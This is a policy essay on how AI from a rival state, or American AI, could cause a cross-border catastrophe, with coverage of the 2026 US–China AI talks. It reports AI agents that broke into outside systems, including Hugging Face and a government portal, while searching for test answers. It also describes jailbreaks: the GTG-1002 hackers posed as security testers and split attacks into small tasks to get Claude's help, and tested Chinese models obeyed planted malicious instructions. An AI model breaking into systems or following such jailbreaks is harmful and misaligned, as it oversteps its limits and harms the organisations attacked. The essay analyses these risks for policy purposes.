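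The main objection is that treating a rival as reckless can make both sides less careful. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology executives have used fear of China. Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI, took out an advertisement telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in an essay against AI safety regulation that the greatest risk of AI was that China would win global dominance. Drexel and Kelley wanted American companies and officials to strengthen their own safety work, but a politician can easily repeat their warning about China and leave out that recommendation.

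Drexel assumes that a country takes more risks when it believes it is behind. If so, widening the American lead should make China more reckless. He and Withers acknowledged in 2024 that China's sense of being at a disadvantage could increase the overall risk of a catastrophe. Yet in CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* he recommends extending the lead as far as possible. He argues that near-equality with an uncooperative China would cause a race to the bottom, that the race is "unavoidably already underway", and that spreading American AI may do more for safety than limited diplomatic agreements.

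A large lead might give American companies time to be careful, and a shortage of chips might leave China with fewer dangerous systems even if it ran each one more carelessly. But the lead helps only if the companies use it to slow down, and a company whose closest rival is in the same city may feel no safer slowing down when China is further behind.

The same report rates the chances of cooperation with China on catastrophic risk as "medium-low", though that is the highest rating it gives any of its four subjects. A modest agreement could require each country to warn the other about any AI accident that might cross a border. This would help no matter which country is more careless, and neither would have to admit to being the careless one. China's handling of SARS and Covid-19 is good reason to doubt that it would always comply, so the United States would still need its own monitoring and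 emergency plans.

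## How a rival state's AI could cause a catastrophe

American planners need to know how an AI catastrophe that starts in China could reach the United States so that they can prepare for it. A rival state's AI could cause a catastrophe abroad by accident, through deliberate use, or by drawing two governments into a conflict that neither wanted. Most of this literature is about China as the rival, but China's rival is the United States, and American AI could cause a catastrophe in China in the same three ways.

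### An accident that crosses a border

Faults spread easily in software that people in many countries use. Suppose a Chinese company publishes the weights of a model, and hospitals in twenty countries build it into a program that calculates drug doses. If the model confuses two units of measurement, patients in all twenty countries get the wrong dose. The company can publish a correction, but it can't recall copies that run on the hospitals' own computers.

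The harm depends on how many people use the model. In its first month, Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had only a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads as DeepSeek R1 had in its first month. This comparison comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government. But foreign use of Chinese AI may be growing. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July.

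An AI agent could also cause harm abroad without anyone there installing it:

1. The agent gets internet access that its developer did not intend.
2. It finds a foreign computer that seems useful for its task.
3. It breaks in.
4. It damages something that many people rely on, such as a payment system.
5. Nobody stops it before the losses become very large.

OpenAI's agents reached the third step when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that they also hacked into an Australian government data portal. An American company's agents have therefore already broken into a foreign government's system.

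An agent looking for test answers has no reason to wreck a payment system, but it could wreck one by mistake. OpenAI's agents knocked their own company's software store out of service by using it heavily. Still, no known case has caused anywhere near $1 billion in damage.

### Why the known incidents are American

Three developers, all American, are publicly known to have had agents that entered other organisations' computers without permission in 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. No comparable case from a Chinese developer appears to be public.

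Disclosure laws explain less of this difference than one might expect. A California official said the Hugging Face attack fell below the state's reporting threshold, and the public cannot request the reports that companies file under SB 53. People learned about the attack because Hugging Face announced it and OpenAI then admitted responsibility. Chinese network operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents since November 2025, but they report to the authorities, who can keep the information secret. American companies also face lawsuits, a free press and employees who talk to reporters.

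Suppose American and Chinese developers each had ten such incidents in a year, and each American incident had a 60 percent chance of becoming public, but each Chinese incident only 5 percent. The public would hear of about six American incidents, and there would be about a 60 percent chance (0.95^10) that it heard of no Chinese ones. The lack of known Chinese cases is therefore weak evidence that Chinese agents are better behaved.

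Censorship is less effective when the victim is abroad, because the victim can publish what happened. But the victim may not know who was responsible. If OpenAI had kept quiet about the Hugging Face attack, people might still blame unknown hackers. An accident caused by a Chinese AI could already have been misattributed in the same way.

A catastrophic AI accident could cross a border. The first steps of such an accident have happened before, but they have never led to damage on that scale, and no publicly known case involved a Chinese system.

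### What US tests of Chinese models found

The danger also depends on what Chinese models can do. CAISI has tested several of them, usually by giving them the same tasks as American models:

| Model | What CAISI tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three DeepSeek models, 2025 | 19 sets of tasks, with four American models for comparison | Behind in performance, cost, security and adoption |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Cyber and software engineering tasks for agents | Below GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 |
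| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Overall capability on a suite of benchmarks | About 8 months behind the best American models |
| Kimi K3, 2026 (preliminary) | A simulated 32-step attack on a company network | Reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models |

The result for DeepSeek V4 Pro, from CAISI (2026), is the easiest to interpret. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, in September 2026. If Chinese developers are also eight months behind in cyber skills, one of them would have a comparable model by about May 2027. In August, DW (2026) described the lag as "just a few months", which would make that date earlier. Both figures combine many skills, so the lag in any one skill could be longer or shorter.

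If that developer published the weights, anyone could remove the safeguards. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra would then have delayed wide access to such abilities by less than a year. That delay is still useful, because defenders could spend it repairing the weaknesses Astra finds.

Kimi K3's average also understates what an attacker could do with it. It completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to establish the success rate, which could plausibly be below 1 percent or above 40 percent. But if the rate were 10 percent and each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried 20 times would have an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real defenders might notice after a few attempts, so this calculation applies best to small networks that nobody watches closely.

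In the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. If a company gave such an agent access to its payroll, a criminal could steal money by emailing the agent malicious instructions.

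CAISI is part of the Commerce Department. The department's secretary, Howard Lutnick, welcomed the DeepSeek results with the claim that "American AI dominates", according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency. Political use of the results doesn't make them wrong, but it is a reason to want independent tests as well. The results also support two different policies. An official who wants export controls can cite the lag as proof that they work, while one who fears Chinese accidents can cite the poor safeguards.

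### GTG-1002

The best-documented case of deliberate use involved a Chinese group and an American model. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how the hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 targets in several countries. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the hackers got into a handful of them.

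Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work. The hackers told it that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing their clients' defences. They also split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, such as scanning a network or checking a password.

Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, it spent one to four hours mapping a target's systems, finding a flaw, and writing and testing an attack. A person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the break-in. Later, Claude might spend two to six hours copying a database and sorting its contents by their value to a spy, and a person would take five to twenty minutes to choose what to steal. The hackers mostly used ordinary, freely available security tools, and the new element was how Claude combined them.

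Claude also made mistakes that slowed the hackers down. It reported obtaining passwords that did not work, and it presented public information as a secret discovery. The hackers had to check all its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic made that judgement more than a year ago, about a much weaker generation of models.

The operation fell far short of a catastrophe. Anthropic reported no deaths, destroyed systems or financial loss. Even with larger losses, the operation would probably fall outside SB 53 because people approved each important step, but the FRONTIER Act's clause on cyber weapons might cover it.

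A hacker who can copy a database can often delete it too. NotPetya cost Merck and Maersk about $1.17 billion between them, so two large victims can be enough to push losses above $1 billion. GTG-1002 had access to several organisations and seems to have handed some of that access to other teams. The harm probably stayed small because the hackers were spying, and spies usually want their victims to keep working normally.

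These details come from Anthropic alone. It did not publish evidence that would let outsiders check its attribution to the Chinese state, and it has a commercial interest in showing that its model is powerful and its security team is good. But a company gains little from announcing that spies used its product against governments.

The case complicates the idea of "a rival state's AI" because the hackers used an American service, so limits on Chinese models would not have prevented the operation. Anthropic had a chance to catch them because it could see their requests and ban their accounts. No company could have done either if the hackers had run a downloaded model on their own computers. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, says that people are already using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve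 humans, Bessent says* (2026).

A government would normally have strong reasons not to cause a catastrophe on purpose. An attack that shut down American hospitals would invite retaliation, and an engineered virus would probably reach the country that released it. Deliberate use therefore seems most dangerous when countries are at war, when a limited attack spreads further than planned, or when terrorists obtain a model that a state's companies developed. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, mentions paralysing cyberattacks and new biological weapons among the terrorist threats that China and the United States both face (Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*).

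Precedent supports this route more than the other two. In the GTG-1002 campaign, hackers got an AI system to do most of the work of a real attack, and NotPetya, a state's cyberattack, did billions of dollars in damage worldwide. No attack is known to have combined that much automation by AI with damage on that scale.

### How an incident could turn into a conflict

Governments' responses could also turn a small AI incident into a catastrophe. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the researcher Christopher LaRoche imagined AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. In a passage quoted in The Straits Times, he wrote that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

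The Hugging Face attack illustrates the problem, because OpenAI did not connect it to its own tests until 20 July. Suppose the victim had been a Chinese power company that noticed the intrusion on 13 July. If Chinese officials had asked the US government for an explanation that day, American officials could honestly have denied any involvement, because even OpenAI did not yet know that its tests were responsible. A week later they would have had to retract the denial, and Chinese officials might reasonably have doubted the second account too.

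**Faulty warnings.** Warning systems have made dangerous mistakes without AI. In September 1983, sunlight reflecting off clouds caused a Soviet satellite system to report five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to use far more missiles.

How believable a warning is depends on what people already expect. Suppose a system never misses a real attack but gives a false alarm once in 10,000 days:

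| Situation | Chance of an attack on a given day | Chance that a warning is real |
|---|---|---|
| Normal times | 1 in 100,000 | About 9 percent |
| Severe crisis | 1 in 1,000 | About 91 percent |

The system is equally reliable in both rows. If AI tools led officials to think that an attack was 100 times as likely as it really was, they would take nine in ten warnings to be real when only one in eleven was. AI could mislead them in this way without controlling any weapon, for example by flooding analysts with fabricated reports of troop movements. It could also make warnings more reliable by comparing satellite images with other evidence faster than people can, so its overall effect is uncertain.

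**Faster military decisions.** Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says the Chinese military wants to use AI to decide and act faster than its opponents. He warns in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. Requiring a person to approve every attack would then offer little protection. Petrov prevented a disaster because he doubted the machine and had time to think. A commander with ninety seconds to decide may not have enough time to think, and after years of accurate recommendations he may not doubt the machine.

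**Sabotage of AI projects.** Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states will not let a rival gain total dominance through AI. A state that saw a rival getting close would sabotage the rival's AI project, first with covert cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, by bombing data centres. They thought this threat could keep the peace, much as the fear of nuclear retaliation has.

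The argument requires each state to judge correctly how close its rival is, which is much harder than counting missiles. A government that overestimated its rival's progress could attack for no good reason. Accidents could also look like sabotage. If OpenAI's agents had searched for test answers at a Chinese laboratory during a crisis, Beijing might have mistaken the search for an American operation to steal or damage its models.

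Past attacks on nuclear projects have sometimes led to military retaliation and sometimes not. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly created, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010 without starting a war. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran fired missiles in return. Unlike Iran, China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, which would probably make each more cautious about attacking the other but would also make a mistake far worse.

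This route is still speculative. False warnings and sabotage have both happened before, but no AI system is known to have started a conflict between states, and Liao says researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start one. The route still deserves attention because a war between nuclear powers could do far more harm than any intrusion that started it.

### China's rules, and its view of the danger

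Beijing also worries about AI accidents. A researcher at a Chinese state think tank warned of a "Chernobyl moment", and in November Xi Jinping called on China and the United States to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

China's rules have an important gap, however. Its 2023 regulation on generative AI covers services offered to the public, but not models that a company is still developing or uses only internally. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal tests, so a similar accident at a Chinese laboratory could involve a model that had never had a security assessment. A break-in would still violate China's cybersecurity laws. A government-backed safety framework from September 2025 lists loss of control and help with biological and chemical weapons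 among the risks of AI, but companies do not have to follow it.

The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 alongside an international summit in Paris, doesn't fill this gap. Singer and colleagues found that it mainly represented China in discussions abroad and did not seem designed to test models itself. The association is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University and research groups under the industry ministry. Some members do test models, for example to see whether they would advise users on making dangerous chemicals, but the quality of this work is sometimes unclear.

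The association's leading experts include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. They have good access to the government, and some of the association's experts have long warned about catastrophic risks. But Singer and colleagues think the government backs the association mostly to have a part in international discussions, and that its immediate priority is economic growth. American officials face much the same conflict, since they also want both safety and a lead in AI.

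Chinese writers often describe the United States as part of the problem. Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua, argues that American talk of existential risk from frontier models presents Silicon Valley's companies as both the source of the danger and the partners everyone needs to control it (Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*). On Dong's account, China's preferred description of AI safety as a "global public good" is also strategic, because it challenges Western dominance.

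China has a more direct argument for worrying about the United States. American companies have the most capable models, and the only publicly known agent break-ins of 2026 involved American companies. A Chinese planner who applied the American argument about China to the United States would have reasonable evidence for its premise about capability, but less for its claim that the government would conceal an accident.

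### The 2026 talks and the incident channel

US and Chinese officials first met specifically to discuss AI risks in Geneva in 2024, without significant results. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Sullivan, negotiating that simple statement took more than a year, partly because Russia had opposed similar wording elsewhere.

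Contacts between the US and China on AI became more frequent in 2026. In April three American specialists went to Shanghai and Beijing to discuss loss of control with researchers, officials and companies. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026), published shortly before Trump's visit to China in May, reported that they found a basis for structured talks. The first formal session on AI followed in September. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led it as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

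When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows slight differences between their statements. The White House wrote of "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and said the next exchange would take place "by November", while China's State Council wrote of AI and said "in November". Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that Bessent suggested future talks could cover uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

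The published statements do not define an "incident". Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asks whether it would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. A threshold like SB 53's would be far too high for this purpose because it would exclude an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, which another government could easily mistake for a deliberate attack. A better test would be whether the other country is likely to notice the incident and misinterpret it. Companies would also have to tell their own governments about incidents quickly, or the officials at each end would have nothing to report.

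A channel also has to stay open when relations are bad. China suspended a military hotline with the United States in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but have rarely used it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Defence officials began separate talks on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before a crisis comes, and that frequent small reports would help build that habit.

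Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". This goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. However, VOA notes that none of the written statements released after the meeting included the agreement. Neither government has explained what counts as a major action, how much a person must do or how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Even a written agreement would be difficult to check, because an inspector cannot easily tell from outside whether a person or a program chose the target.

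Competition continued alongside the talks. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks on AI. But he considers an arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. As of early December, neither government seems to have announced that the incident channel is working. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
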